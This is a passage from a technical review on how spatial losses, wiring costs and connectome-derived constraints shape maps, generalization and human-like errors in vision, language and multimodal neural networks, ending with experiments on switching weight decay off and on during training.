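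Both tasks produced orientation maps, but only self-supervised training produced category patches. Lee and DiCarlo did obtain face clusters by training on labels, using a differently fitted loss. The choice of $\alpha$ may also explain why the label-trained network lacked patches here, since the researchers chose 0.25 because it suited the self-supervised network.

The early layer matched the macaque's V1 well in some respects. Its orientation maps had a smoothness between 0.64 and 0.83 across five random starts, compared with 0.68 in the macaque, and its maps of colour and of preference for fine or coarse stripes were about as smooth as the macaque's. It had fewer pinwheels, between 2.0 and 2.3 compared with about 3.1 in the macaque. That comparison requires rescaling, because the pattern repeats every 3.5 millimetres in the model and every millimetre in the macaque.

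Orientation maps had a smoothness of 0.28 to 0.39 in networks trained without the spatial loss, but below 0.05 in untrained networks with random positions. Arranging the units' positions beforehand probably accounts for some of this difference. Units that share a filter prefer the same angle whatever the filter's weights are, so grouping them into neighbourhoods makes the later map smoother.

Margalit and colleagues compared the late layer with fMRI scans of eight people. The number and size of its patches did not differ significantly from those in the human brain. These counts depend on how selective a unit must be to belong to a patch, a threshold the researchers set separately for the brain and each kind of model. As in the brain, face-selective units were near body-selective ones and away from place-selective ones, though the network separated faces from places more strongly. However,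 the network had object patches, which the human scans lacked, and a large central place patch with face patches on both sides, an arrangement not found in people.

### What the spatial loss changes besides the layout

Training with a spatial loss changes a network's weights, so it can also affect the network's answers. Margalit and colleagues tested how well a simple readout from self-supervised networks could name the object in a photograph. The readout was right 43.9% of the time with the spatial loss and 48.5% without it. In the early layer, between 20% and 31% of units were sharply tuned with the spatial loss, compared with 35% to 50% without it and 45% in the macaque, so the loss made single units less brain-like in this respect.

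It had the opposite effect on the late layer's dimensionality, which measures how many independent ways the activity varies:

$$\text{ED} = \frac{\left(\sum_i v_i\right)^2}{\sum_i v_i^2}$$

Here $v_i$ is the variance of the activity along its $i$-th independent direction. If ten directions have equal variance, the effective dimensionality is 10. If one of the ten accounts for 90% of the variance and the other nine share the rest equally, it is about 1.2.

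Human ventral temporal cortex had an estimated dimensionality of 16.7. Self-supervised networks scored 27.8 without the spatial loss and 13.2 with it, while networks trained on labelled categories scored 76.8 without it and 42.7 with it. The absolute version of the loss reduced the score to 6.5. A loss that makes neighbouring units more alike should reduce dimensionality, so the decrease is expected, but the formula doesn't set a target near the human value. That value comes from fMRI, which averages the activity of many neurons at each point, so it may underestimate the true dimensionality.

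Lower dimensionality did not improve scores on the usual test of a brain model, which predicts each neuron's response from a weighted sum of all the model's units. Networks with and without the spatial loss scored about the same. Margalit and colleagues suspected that this test is too permissive, a problem that also arose with the grid-cell networks. They paired each point in the brain scans with a single unit and measured how closely their responses matched on new images. On this stricter test, the topographic network did substantially better than the alternatives, and the match was best at an $\alpha$ of 0.25.

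The same setting worked best for most of the other comparisons. No organized maps formed without the spatial loss, and the maps deteriorated when its weight was too high. The pinwheels, the patches and the smoothness of both maps were closest to those in brains at weights between 0.1 and 0.25. This resembles the middle range of penalty strength in the recurrent networks penalized for wiring.

The researchers also estimated how much wire the layout would need between layers. For a given photograph, they found the most active units in two adjacent layers, added imaginary fibres between the layers until the active units were close enough to a fibre, and summed the fibres' lengths. The total length fell as $\alpha$ rose, although training had never penalized it. Accuracy also fell. Part of the drop in length follows from the method, since a few fibres can serve clustered active units. The estimate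 leaves out wiring within a layer because the network has no such connections.

### Penalizing the connections themselves

Blauch and colleagues put a price on each connection instead. They modified the penalty that Jacobs and Jordan had used three decades earlier:

$$L_w = \sum_{i,j} D_{ij}^2\,\frac{w_{ij}^2}{1+w_{ij}^2}$$

Doubling the length $D_{ij}$ of a connection quadruples its penalty. Strengthening the connection also raises the penalty, but by less and less as the weight grows. At a length of 1, the penalty is 0.5 for a weight of 1 and 0.9 for a weight of 3, and it never exceeds 1.

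Their model has three successive areas, each a grid of 32 by 32 positions, and it learned to recognize faces, objects and scenes. The wiring cost alone produced only weak maps. Clear patches for each type of image appeared when the researchers also required connections from one area to the next to be excitatory, meaning they can increase a unit's activity but never reduce it. Most long-range connections in the cortex are excitatory.

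The sign of the weights matters because neighbouring units receive most of their input from the same nearby sources. If weights can be negative, faces can excite one unit and suppress its neighbour with the same amount of wiring. When all weights are positive, shared inputs push both units in the same direction. Units that all responded alike would carry little information, so similarity has to fall off with distance. The networks developed this fall-off even though no term in the loss required it.

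Across the range that Blauch and colleagues tested, making the wiring penalty ten times heavier cut the wiring cost roughly tenfold and barely affected recognition accuracy. The patches were specialized but not separate. When the researchers silenced 20% of the units around the centre of the face patch, face recognition suffered most, but object and scene recognition also declined.

Margalit and colleagues assume that similarity between units' responses falls with distance and find that this shortens wiring, whereas Blauch and colleagues penalize wire length and find that similarity then falls with distance. The second result also depends on several other features of the model, including excitatory connections and a normalization step that makes units compete. The model's input comes from a large pretrained network with no wiring penalty, so it provides no evidence about maps in V1. Blauch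 and colleagues also chose the penalty strength that produced the most topographic organization.

The method that assumes more has matched the brain better so far. When Margalit and colleagues ran a version of the connection-cost model on their own tests, it produced more than twice as many patches as the human brain has, and its patterns of category selectivity were less like human ones. Neither method explains why face patches occupy similar places in different people, and in the connection-cost model the patches' positions changed with the random initialization. Blauch and colleagues suspect that connections to other regions, such as those for language and social perception, determine the positions.

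Margalit and colleagues ask whether a developing brain regulates the length of its fibres directly or makes neighbouring neurons respond alike, which then shortens the fibres. If development uses the second, local rule, an emulation that included it would still form maps even without a penalty on wire length.

### Maps in language models

A language model doesn't process images, so any map it forms must come from relationships among words. For *TopoLM*, Rathi, Mehrer and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer, the standard type of language model, to predict the next word while minimizing the same relative spatial loss. They arranged each layer's 784 units on a 28-by-28 grid and shuffled the units' positions differently in every layer. Without the shuffling, the model lowered its spatial loss by passing the same pattern from layer to layer.

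A network of human brain regions responds more to sentences than to strings of invented words. The same comparison revealed clusters of language-selective units in TopoLM, most of which responded similarly to one another, as the human regions do. The human regions also respond more to sentences than to lists of unconnected words, but TopoLM's clusters did not, and neither did an otherwise identical model trained without the spatial loss.

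Rathi and colleagues then looked for clusters that prefer nouns or verbs, which other researchers had found in people. They measured clustering with Moran's I, which is near 1 when neighbours have similar preferences and near 0 when preferences are scattered at random. The human scans scored 0.96, TopoLM 0.48 and the comparison model 0.11. The researchers also blurred the models' activity to imitate the averaging in fMRI scans. This raised TopoLM's score to 0.81 and the comparison model's to 0.60, so a high score in blurred data is weak evidence by itself.

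In an earlier brain-scan experiment, responses to nouns and verbs differed only when the words were concrete. TopoLM showed a similar pattern, although it was given no information about which words were concrete. Its noun and verb clusters were strong for concrete words (0.80) and weak for abstract ones (0.23), while the comparison model scored about 0.1 for both.

The spatial loss made next-word prediction slightly worse. On average, TopoLM's predictions were about as uncertain as a choice among 22 equally likely word fragments, compared with 19 for the model trained without the spatial loss. TopoLM scored lower on a test of grammatical knowledge (0.71 versus 0.76) but higher on a set of language tasks for which both models received extra training (0.68 versus 0.65). Predictions of human brain activity based on TopoLM correlated with the measurements at 0.78, compared with 0.80 for the other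 model.

*Topoformer* (Binhuraib, Tuckute and Blauch, 2025) restricts connections instead of adding a loss. In a transformer, each word produces a query, which the model compares with the keys of other words to decide how much each should influence that word. *Topoformer* arranges query and key units on grids and links each key unit only to a local pool of query units. It also restricts a later step in the same mechanism to local connections. Binhuraib and colleagues report that the model did as well on language benchmarks as one without these restrictions. It developed organized maps on eight sets of linguistic tests, and the main patterns in those maps aligned with patterns in the human language network.

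Rathi and colleagues applied their own tests to a pretrained Topoformer. It had language-selective clusters, but few of its units distinguished significantly between nouns and verbs. The units' preferences still formed smooth patterns, with a Moran's I of 0.66, higher than TopoLM's. Moran's I was about the same for concrete words (0.60) and abstract ones (0.61). The comparison puts Topoformer at a disadvantage because it learned from much less text and its maps cover only the part of the model that relates words to one another, which matters little when the test items are one or two words long.

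### One sheet for vision, sound and language

Each of these models has a separate sheet for every layer, whereas the cortex is one continuous surface. In *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model*, AlKhamissi, Mehrer and colleagues (2026) put all the layers on a single sheet. They started with Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, a model that processes video, sound and text. To create the new model, Topo-Omni, they trained it further on about 4,500 videos to reproduce the original's outputs while minimizing a spatial loss.

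The model's visual part developed clusters for faces, scenes, objects, bodies and written words, and its auditory part developed clusters for speech and voices. Clusters in the language part responded most strongly to sentences, demanding arithmetic, or questions about other people's beliefs. The researchers compared the average responses of several clusters with those of the corresponding regions in people. Across ten kinds of stimulus, the correlation was 0.88 for faces and 0.89 for objects. It was 0.69 for speech, 0.63 for scenes and 0.61 for written words, but the last two correlations were not statistically significant.

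A model trained without the spatial loss matched the human visual responses about equally well, so the loss does not explain these correlations. The pretrained model already distinguished faces from objects, and the spatial loss mainly gathered units with similar preferences into clusters. It did this only partly, producing smooth maps of position in the visual field but no clear pinwheels. AlKhamissi and colleagues decided in advance where the sheets for vision, sound and language would meet, so the model cannot explain that part of the brain's layout.

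Unlike the topographic vision network and TopoLM, Topo-Omni showed no measurable drop in performance. It answered 43.8% of questions correctly on a test that combines images, sound and text, compared with 43.7% for the model trained without the spatial loss and 43.4% for the original model. Its predictions of brain activity differed from theirs by a statistically significant amount in only one of twelve regions, and that difference was negligible in size. Deb, Deb and Ratan Murty (2025) likewise report in *TopoNets* that their loss function creates topography in both vision and language models without significantly reducing performance.

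AlKhamissi and colleagues also tested whether the clusters affect the model's behaviour. Suppressing the 10% of visual units most selective for faces left the model almost unable to identify faces but had little effect on other categories. But they chose those units by their responses rather than their positions, and the same procedure works in models without maps.

They then used the model to search for unknown regions. The model grouped video clips into categories, including animals and natural landscapes. In existing scans of people watching films, both of these categories activated areas of the prefrontal cortex. The evidence comes from one dataset, and the researchers note that a model without topography could also have produced the categories.

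### Whether the loss builds in the result

A loss that rewards neighbouring units for responding alike will group similar units together. Blauch and colleagues therefore object that topographic deep networks impose the organization they are meant to explain. The objection applies most directly to Lee and DiCarlo's network, whose target curve came from the cortical area the model was supposed to predict. It also applies to any claim based on clustering alone. For example, Topoformer's preferences for nouns and verbs vary smoothly but are mostly insignificant.

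The spatial loss has no terms for faces, edges or nouns, so what the clusters represent depends on the task and the data. With the same spatial loss, self-supervised networks formed category patches but networks trained on labels did not. When Margalit and colleagues trained networks on noise or simple artificial patterns instead of photographs, they obtained maps like those in V1 but not like those in higher areas. TopoLM's contrast between concrete and abstract words is also hard to attribute to the spatial loss, which treats all words alike.

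The formula also does not specify that face units should sit near body units and far from place units, so this part of the layout is not built in. Finzi and colleagues (2022) found that a similar local constraint also produced large-scale divisions resembling the brain's parallel visual processing streams (*Topographic DCNNs Trained on a Single Self-Supervised Task Capture the Functional Organization*). The size of the patches is less convincing evidence, because Margalit and colleagues took the size of each sheet, and of the neighbourhoods within it, from measurements of real cortex, and chose $\alpha$ by comparing the resulting maps with brains.

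Spatially constrained networks can also make wrong predictions. *Investigating action topography in visual cortex and deep artificial neural networks* tested them on two parts of the human visual cortex. The layout of the ventral part depends mainly on whether an object is animate, and the networks reproduced that division. The layout of the lateral part depends on how strongly an object is associated with action, and the networks failed to reproduce it. They had learned from still photographs without handling objects, so the failure may be due to the training task rather than the spatial constraint.

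## Whether these constraints make networks generalize better or more like people

A network can resemble the cortex and still handle new situations no better than an ordinary network. Studies that report a benefit from brain-like constraints usually measure how fast a network learns, how well it withstands noise, whether it answers correctly in kinds of cases that were absent from its training, or whether its errors match people's. A network can do well on one of these measures without doing well on the others. For example, it may learn in half the time but reach the same solution as a slower network, and if its errors match people's, it gets the same cases wrong as they do.

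### Learning speed

Networks that evolved under a connection cost took fewer generations to adapt to a recombined task. In *Winning the lottery with neural connectivity constraints*, Khona, Chandra and colleagues (2022) found a comparable gain with an ordinary training algorithm. They placed recurrent units on a square grid and allowed connections only between units within a distance $d$ of each other, with no penalty on those connections.

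On the 20 laboratory tasks that Liu and colleagues later used, networks with this limit learned faster than fully connected ones at every value of $d$, including $d = 0$, where each unit connects only to itself. A unit whose connection to itself has a weight of 1 adds each new input to its current value, and these running totals were enough to solve the tasks. The network of isolated units also contained 12 clusters of units that were active in the same tasks, because the units in a cluster had similar input weights. Functional clusters are therefore weak evidence that the units in them work together.

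Khona and colleagues then added 64 harder tasks, in which a network might have to judge how long a delay had lasted or produce a sequence of directions. Isolated units never got above 50% on the full set of 84. The other networks reached these accuracies after 10,000 training steps:

| Network | Recurrent connections | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2,500 units, connections up to distance 6 | 282,000 | 0.80 |
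| 2,500 units, connections up to distance 10 | 792,000 | 0.82 |
| 2,500 units, fully connected | 6,250,000 | 0.71 |
| 676 units, fully connected | 457,000 | 0.69 |
| 2,500 units, L1 weight penalty at its best strength | 687,000 | 0.73 |

The small fully connected network had about as many connections as the local ones but learned no faster than the large one. Learning sped up when a limited number of connections was spread over many units. Where the connections went mattered much less, since random networks with the same number of inputs per unit learned almost as fast as local ones. A wiring cost would therefore speed up learning mainly by making a network sparse.

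The L1 penalty also makes networks sparse, but it helped little, and at ten to a hundred times its best strength it either didn't help or did harm. A network with such a penalty starts with all its connections and has to learn which ones to drop, which may take up the time that sparseness would save. The experiment tested the networks only on tasks they had practised.

### Robustness to noise

Noise can enter a network through its weights or through its input, and protection against one does not guarantee protection against the other. Truong and Hasson (2025), in *Improved robustness and functional localization in topographic CNNs through weight similarity*, trained small image classifiers in which the units of one layer sat on an 11-by-11 grid. Training penalized some networks when neighbouring units had different incoming weights and others when neighbours responded differently to the same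 images. A comparison group had no spatial constraint. For each penalty, the researchers trained ten networks at each of six strengths, once on handwritten digits and once on small colour photographs.

They then added random noise to the weights between the grid and the output. On the digits, accuracy fell by 5% to 10% in networks trained for similar weights and by 10% to 20% in those trained for similar responses. On the photographs, the networks trained for similar responses again lost about twice as much accuracy. Networks without a constraint also lost more than those trained for similar weights.

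Redundancy probably explains the protection. If four units carry the same signal, their combined contribution to the output is four times that of one unit, while independent errors in their weights typically add up to only twice the size of one error. The penalty on responses spread redundancy less evenly. Training satisfied it by making some pairs of units almost identical and leaving many others unrelated to their neighbours, so no smooth map formed.

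The benefit mostly disappeared when Truong and Hasson corrupted the test images instead of the weights. Similar weights still generally worked better than similar responses, but only networks with the strongest weight penalty matched or beat the unconstrained ones. Moderate penalties also reduced accuracy on clean images by up to 3%. Units in networks with similar weights were silent less often than those in the other networks, so their code was less sparse.

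Giving neighbouring units similar weights can even make a network more fragile. *End-to-end topographic networks as models of cortical map formation* introduced all-topographic networks, which are also trained to do this. In one version, removing the quarter of units with the most uniform neighbourhoods lowered accuracy from 36% to 29%, while removing the same number from the most varied neighbourhoods lowered it to 10%. A network trained without this constraint never fell below 26% in the same test. The constraint had concentrated the useful variety at the centre of each sheet, where most of the objects in the training photographs appeared, so removing units there lowered accuracy much more than removing them elsewhere.

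### New combinations of familiar things

A stricter test of generalization leaves some combinations of features out of training. A network might be trained on red squares, blue squares and blue circles, then tested on a red circle. Researchers call success on such cases compositional generalization. Single-variable codes seem well suited to it, because if one neuron represents colour and another represents shape, a red circle only combines two familiar activity levels.

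A single-variable code does not always generalize better than a rotated one. In the example of two neurons that encode position in a square box, a weighted sum of their rates recovers either coordinate under both codes. If a network learns this weighted sum from examples, with a penalty on its squared weights, it will give the same answers with either code, including on new combinations of coordinates. This is because rotating the weights along with the code changes neither the output nor the sum of the squared weights.

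The single-variable code helps only a learner that treats individual neurons as special, for instance by preferring few connections. If the learner is penalized for the absolute size of its weights, the penalty is 1 for reading one coordinate from the single-variable code and 1.41 for reading it from the mixture. A penalty on the readout's wiring could therefore make a single-variable code help generalization even where the code alone makes no difference.

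Experiments provide stronger evidence that these constraints speed up learning than that they help networks handle new combinations. In *Are Disentangled Representations Helpful for Abstract Visual Reasoning?* (2019), van Steenkiste, Locatello and colleagues used codes from 360 trained models to train 3,600 other networks on visual puzzles. The networks learned faster and from fewer examples when the codes came closer to representing one variable per neuron.

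Montero, Ludwig and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Disentanglement in Generalisation*, tested whether networks could reconstruct images containing combinations of features left out of training. The networks succeeded only in the easier cases, however well their codes separated the variables. Supplying a code that separated the variables perfectly did not solve the problem. The part of the network that turns the code into an image still has to learn how the variables act together, and it can learn this only from the combinations in its training data.

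Schott, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2022) reached a similar conclusion on a larger scale in *Visual Representation Learning Does Not Generalize Strongly Within the Same Domain*. They trained more than 2,000 models with 17 methods, some with labels and some without. The models had to infer properties such as an object's size or position. The test images recombined familiar values of these properties or went beyond the range seen in training, for example by showing large objects after training on small and medium ones. All the methods performed poorly, and they did even worse on more realistic images.

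One of their findings does favour separation. When a single property took an unfamiliar value, models usually misjudged that property but still inferred the others fairly well, which limited the effect of the error.

None of these studies used the three penalties that Whittington and colleagues combined to separate variables. But better separation alone is unlikely to be enough, since Montero and colleagues' networks failed even when the variables were perfectly separated. Applying the same penalties to the whole network might also change how it uses the code, but this is untested.

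### Errors that match people's

People recognize an object more easily in the part of the visual field where they usually see it. To test whether networks share this bias, the researchers who built the all-topographic networks showed 30 people objects from 16 categories, each for 40 milliseconds at one of 25 positions on a screen. A patterned image then replaced the object to limit further processing. The researchers mapped how accuracy varied with position for each category, and made the same maps for networks that had learned 565 categories from natural photographs.

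A convolutional network shares its filters across the image, so it can have little bias of this kind. An all-topographic network learns separate filters for each location, subject to the smoothness rule. The researchers also trained networks with separate filters and no smoothness penalty:

| Network | Accuracy on photographs | Match to human maps | Match to human differences between categories |
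|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 43% | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Separate filters, no penalty | 37% | 0.24 | 0.08 |
| Separate filters, moderate penalty | 36% | 0.31 | 0.19 |
| Separate filters, strong penalty | 36% | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| Estimated ceiling from the human data | | 0.87 | 0.67 |

The matches are correlations. The last column compares which categories have similar maps, so a general preference for the centre of the image does not count toward that match.

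Dropping the shared filters alone accounts for more than half of the improvement in the overall maps. The smoothness penalty contributes more to the match between categories. Networks trained on photographs that had been shifted toward the bottom right matched people less well, so the bias depends on where objects appear during training as well as on the constraint. *End-to-end topographic networks* also tested the topographic networks of Margalit and colleagues, which have brain-like maps but are convolutional. Their correlations with the human maps were 0.09 and −0.08, depending on the training task, so a brain-like map is evidently not enough to produce human-like errors.

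The training task matters too. Self-supervised training raised the all-topographic networks' accuracy to 41% and kept most of the match to the overall maps (0.27), but the match between categories disappeared (−0.01). This complicates the search for a single way to build a brain-like network, because self-supervised training produced the category patches in Margalit and colleagues' network.

These are the clearest results so far in which a spatial constraint makes a network's errors more like people's, but the constrained networks were also less accurate than the convolutional one. The comparison covered one narrow kind of error, and even the best constrained network remained far below the ceiling. The constraints also reduced estimated energy use, although no term in the loss penalized activity. The network with the strongest smoothness penalty used 63% less energy than the one with separate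 filters alone, which used about a tenth as much as the convolutional network.

### Networks with measured brain wiring

Researchers can copy structure from a real brain instead of penalizing connections and waiting for structure to appear. In *Harnessing cortical geometry, wiring, and function as inductive biases*, Shakiba, Rokni and colleagues (2026) used recordings and anatomy from nearly 12,000 excitatory neurons in the visual cortex of one mouse. They compared 11 versions of a recurrent network on three tasks: remembering a goal and choosing a move toward it, judging the main direction in a noisy stimulus, and responding to one signal but not another.

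Some versions began training with weights based on how closely the activity of pairs of mouse neurons had been related. Some placed units at the real neurons' positions, and most penalized long connections. The best version reached accuracies of 0.985, 0.880 and 0.951. The starting weights made the largest difference, and real positions gave a smaller gain over a regular grid. A version that shuffled the weights across positions did equally well, so it did not matter which neuron received which weights. Performance declined when the researchers instead drew new values from the same overall distribution, so the weights contained some useful pattern.

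Several of the networks without these features stayed near chance on the second and third tasks. Recurrent networks with random starting weights can normally learn simple decisions like these, so the training procedure may have worked poorly from random starts. If so, the mouse data helped mostly by providing a better starting point. The networks also did not need modular wiring to succeed, since the version with the best scores was only weakly modular, while some others reached a modularity (Q) of 0.4 to 0.5.

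Dhiman (2026), in *Topological Sensitivity in Connectome-Constrained Neural Networks*, shows how easily a comparison can favour the brain by accident. The study trained networks to detect the direction of a moving edge. It compared a network wired like the fruit fly's visual system, with 45,669 units and 1.5 million connections, to a randomly wired network of the same size. At first, both started with weights from a trained network that had the fly's wiring. After five training steps, the loss was 0.514 for the fly's wiring and 0.698 for the random wiring.

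When both networks started from the same random weights, that difference shrank to 0.002, in the random network's favour. The fly network still had slightly lower activity, but this advantage also disappeared against rewired networks that kept each unit's number of inputs and outputs.

Dhiman measured only the first five and ten steps of training, so a difference could still emerge later. The rewired networks were also closer to the fly than the description suggests, because the program swapped the ends of 250,000 pairs of connections, leaving at least two thirds of the 1.5 million unchanged. This weakens the conclusion about activity but not the one about the loss, since the advantage in loss had already disappeared in the comparison with the fully random network.

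#### Where a larger wiring budget raised accuracy

In *Structure alone supports efficient visual computation in the Drosophila visual system*, Correig-Fraga, Guimerà and Sales-Pardo (2026) attached a model of the fly's eye to the connectome of the whole adult fly brain. Training adjusted only the strength of existing synapses and the neurons' thresholds. Signals travelled for three steps before a simple readout made a decision from neurons in the fly's mushroom body.

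The researchers compared the fly's wiring with four kinds of randomized wiring. They estimated the wiring cost between two neurons as the distance between their cell bodies times the number of synapses joining them.

| Wiring | Total wire | Connection lengths | Accuracy compared with the fly's wiring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connections rewired freely | Much more | Much longer | Higher |
| Rewired freely, then thinned at random | Same | Longer on average | Higher |
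| Synapses shuffled among pairs a similar distance apart | Same | Same | Slightly lower |
| Synapse counts shuffled among each neuron's own partners at similar distances | About the same | About the same | Slightly lower |

These differences appeared on two tasks, telling circles from stars and judging which of two colours had more dots. All the networks solved a third task, telling blue from yellow. On the shape task, networks with the fly's wiring were right 64% of the time, and freely rewired networks 70%. This suggests that an animal with no limit on wire would see shapes better with less orderly connections.

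In Correig-Fraga and colleagues' comparison, the fly's wiring was the most accurate only when the other networks had to match its connection lengths as well as its total amount of wire. Thinned networks with the same total amount of wire, but fewer and longer connections, were more accurate. They are an exception to the researchers' conclusion that the fly's wiring is the most accurate for a given amount of wire.

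This model may overstate the benefit of long connections. They carried activity to almost every neuron by the second step, and the readout came after the third. A real brain has more time, and it also has to grow long fibres and supply them with energy. Still, the fly model is not the only one to perform better with more wiring. Bullinaria's fully connected networks learned fastest, and Béna and Goodman's networks became more accurate with more links between modules.

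People find it harder to compare two quantities when their ratio is close to 1. On the dot task, the network with the fly's wiring showed the same pattern, with 64% correct at a ratio of 1.5 and 85% at a ratio of 5. The randomized networks showed it too, so an error pattern shared with people can come from the task itself rather than from any particular wiring.

### When individual units can do more

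Most of the networks discussed so far have very simple units, whereas a real neuron can combine its inputs in complex ways and over several timescales. If simple units benefit from helpful wiring because they can do so little themselves, more capable units should need it less. Adorante, Spieler and Levina (2026) tested this in *The Computational Value of Sensory-Aligned Receptive Fields Depends on Neuronal Expressivity*, using units that each contain a small network and an adjustable number of memory variables.

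The networks learned to recognize spoken digits or hand gestures. In the structured condition, each unit received sound from a narrow band of frequencies or movement in a single direction. In the random condition, each unit received about the same number of inputs, drawn at random. The tests included people who were not in the training data, so they measured a modest kind of generalization.

When the researchers varied the size of the network, structured inputs improved accuracy by up to 2.5 percentage points on speech and 7.3 points on gestures. As they gave each unit more memory, the advantage on speech fell from about one point to zero, though none of these differences was statistically significant. The advantage on gestures rose from 4.6 points with three memory variables to about 7 at intermediate values, then fell to 2.5 with 21.

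The structure also had to suit the task. Scrambling the order of the frequencies removed the advantage on speech. When photographs were filmed with the same artificial camera motion for every category, sorting inputs by location helped networks recognize them, but sorting by direction of movement did not. A restriction on connections seems to improve generalization when it follows a regularity in the world that is relevant to the task. Wiring cost follows such a regularity where nearby neurons receive related inputs, as in much of the sensory cortex, but may not help elsewhere.

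Networks whose units received the entire speech signal overfitted their training data and did worse on new speakers. A penalty on the input weights corrected much of this, but the networks still scored 1.2 points lower than those with structured inputs. That difference was not statistically significant, although Adorante and colleagues treat it as a sign that sparseness cannot fully replace the right structure.

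They also tried modular and small-world connections among the recurrent units and found no consistent benefit. They point out that such arrangements allow short paths with little wiring, but the units in their networks had no positions and no limit on wiring. This suggests that some features of cortical wiring solve a problem that exists only when wiring is limited.

If capable units compensate for less helpful wiring, models with simple units may exaggerate how much an animal's thinking depends on its wiring. Larger training sets can also compensate for less helpful wiring. Adorante and colleagues cite research in which vision transformers, given enough capacity and data, matched convolutional networks, which build in stronger assumptions about images.

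### Models trained without wiring costs

The most capable AI systems are the main evidence that a learner can generalize widely without biological constraints. The units of a large language model normally have no positions in space, so long connections are not penalized more than short ones. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) lists some of the results reported for such models: gold-medal performance at the world finals of a programming contest, computer-checked progress on the Navier–Stokes problem in fluid dynamics, and a formalization of the generalized Riemann hypothesis in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. To produce new mathematics, a system must do more than repeat its training examples.

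The same models still fail at some things people find easy. Kelly and colleagues wrote 544 questions in groups of four close variants, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. They averaged 86% on a stricter score, which required answering each of the four variants correctly four times in a row. About 73% of all wrong answers came from misreading an image, most often misjudging a position or direction or miscounting.

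Different questions were hard for people and for models. Four people attempted each of 315 candidate questions with only pen and paper. They got 84% of the vision questions right and 76% of those on mathematics and step-by-step procedures. The models got 83% right on vision and 98% on mathematics and procedures. Across 19 narrower categories, human and model accuracy were negatively correlated (−0.64). People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. Counting objects and reading text in images were among the easiest categories for people and the hardest for models.

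The selection of questions affects these numbers, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one model had got wrong and calculated the models' averages from this smaller final set. But the five models used to choose the questions showed the same order of difficulty across all 315, so the reversal is probably not just a result of the later filtering. The consistency score has no human equivalent, because people answered only one question from each group.

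Some model errors resemble human ones. In 8% of wrong answers, a model accepted a false premise or solved a well-known puzzle instead of the altered version it was given. When Kelly and colleagues asked people about an event that never happened, three out of four named a real treaty.

The lack of a spatial layout like the brain's may not explain the visual errors. In *FlowBench* (2026), models did better than people on questions about the positions of objects after a movement. People scored 71% and GPT-6 Astra 86% on judging whether objects are within a given distance, and 87% and 94% on comparisons such as which object is closer. People and models answered different subsets of the questions, so the gaps are approximate.

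People also had trouble updating their answers. They were right 84% of the time when the movement left the answer unchanged and 69% when the answer changed. On depth questions where the answer changed, every time people were wrong, they gave the answer that had been correct before the movement. The models did well without explicit 3D inputs or special geometry modules, though it is unclear from the evaluation whether scale, data or something else was responsible.

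Frontier models are still constrained, however. Developers commonly train them with weight decay, which pulls every weight slightly toward zero at each step, much as a penalty on squared weights does. Limited computation also restricts how large a model can be and how much data it can learn from. To save computation, many models use only some of their weights for each word, which loosely resembles sparse activity. The success of these models shows that a learner can generalize widely without penalties for long connections or spikes, but it does not show how a learner with no constraints would behave.

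Language models learn from text written by people, whose brains have limited space and energy for connections and spikes. If those limits shaped the concepts people use, a model could learn some of that structure from the text without having the same limits itself. The success of these models is therefore stronger evidence that a learner does not need brain-like wiring than that such wiring had no influence on human thought.

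### Limits on time, computation and communication

Physical constraints could matter for reasons that have little to do with modules or maps. Griffiths (2020) argues in *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* that human intelligence has its particular character because people have limited time, computation and communication.

The argument starts from the limits people face. Life is short, so people have to learn from few examples, which requires strong inductive biases. A brain can do only so much computation, so people have to break large problems into parts and decide which parts to think about. People cannot copy knowledge directly from one brain to another, so they depend on language and teaching, which allow culture to accumulate over generations. These limits are much weaker for AI systems. A language model can train on more text than anyone could read in a lifetime,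 and its operators can add processors and copy its weights exactly.

On this account, the energy budget matters because it helps keep the brain's capacity small. *Less is More* (2025) attributes the narrow limits of working memory to the brain's energy constraints and treats them as "a design principle for parsimony and simplicity". The account does not require any particular wiring, so a machine with a quite different internal structure might come to think in some of the same ways if it had to learn from as little experience and with as little computation as a person does. A network with perfectly brain-like maps but unlimited data would have less need for the habits Griffiths describes.

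Kelly and colleagues' results allow a rough check on the role of computation. They ran Gemini 4 Carbon with a high and a low limit on reasoning before it answered. With the high limit, its consistency score was 98% on mathematics and procedures and 70% on vision. With the low limit, its vision score fell only to 67%, but its score on mathematics and procedures fell to 55%. With less computation, symbolic questions were harder for the model than pictures, as they were for people.

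Smaller models also made mistakes similar to people's. The smallest models from the three companies tested accounted for 111 of the 132 failures to carry out a simple text procedure. When people were asked to list the capital letters in a sentence, three out of four left one out or added one.

The parallel is limited, since even the two lowest-scoring models did worse on vision than on mathematics and procedures, while people do better on vision. Restricting a finished model is also a weak test of Griffiths's argument, which concerns minds that developed under such limits. A better test would be to train models from the beginning with human amounts of experience and computation, then compare their errors with people's on problems new to both.

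## What happens when a constraint is removed after training has begun

Most of the experiments so far compared networks trained with a constraint to networks trained without it. Removing a constraint after a network has learned under it is a different intervention, because the network starts from a solution that the constraint helped to select rather than from random weights. An adult brain formed its connections while wiring and energy were scarce, so only the later removal resembles a change to an adult brain.

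The effect of removing a constraint can depend on what the network learns next. The length penalty left the two-input unit near (1, 0), with the distant input almost disconnected. Suppose the penalty is removed and the correct output then doubles, so the weights must add up to 2. Plain training raises both weights by the same amount and ends near (1.5, 0.5), with a quarter of the total weight on the long connection. If the penalty had stayed, the long connection would have grown at first and then shrunk, leaving the unit near (2, 0).

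### Switching weight decay off and on

Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2019), in *Time Matters in Regularizing Deep Networks*, tested whether the timing of a penalty matters. They trained two standard image classifiers, ResNet-18 and All-CNN, on small colour photographs from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Training lasted 200 epochs, or passes through the photographs, with 50 more when a penalty started very late. The main penalty was weight decay, which pulls every weight toward zero. It resembles a penalty on the strength of synapses but ignores their length.

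In one set of runs, weight decay was switched off partway through training. Networks that lost it after about epoch 100 ended with a test error of around 5%, about the same as networks that kept it to the end. All-CNN even did better when weight decay stopped at epoch 75. In another set, which began without weight decay, adding it at epoch 50 gave a test error of about 7%, roughly as bad as never using it.

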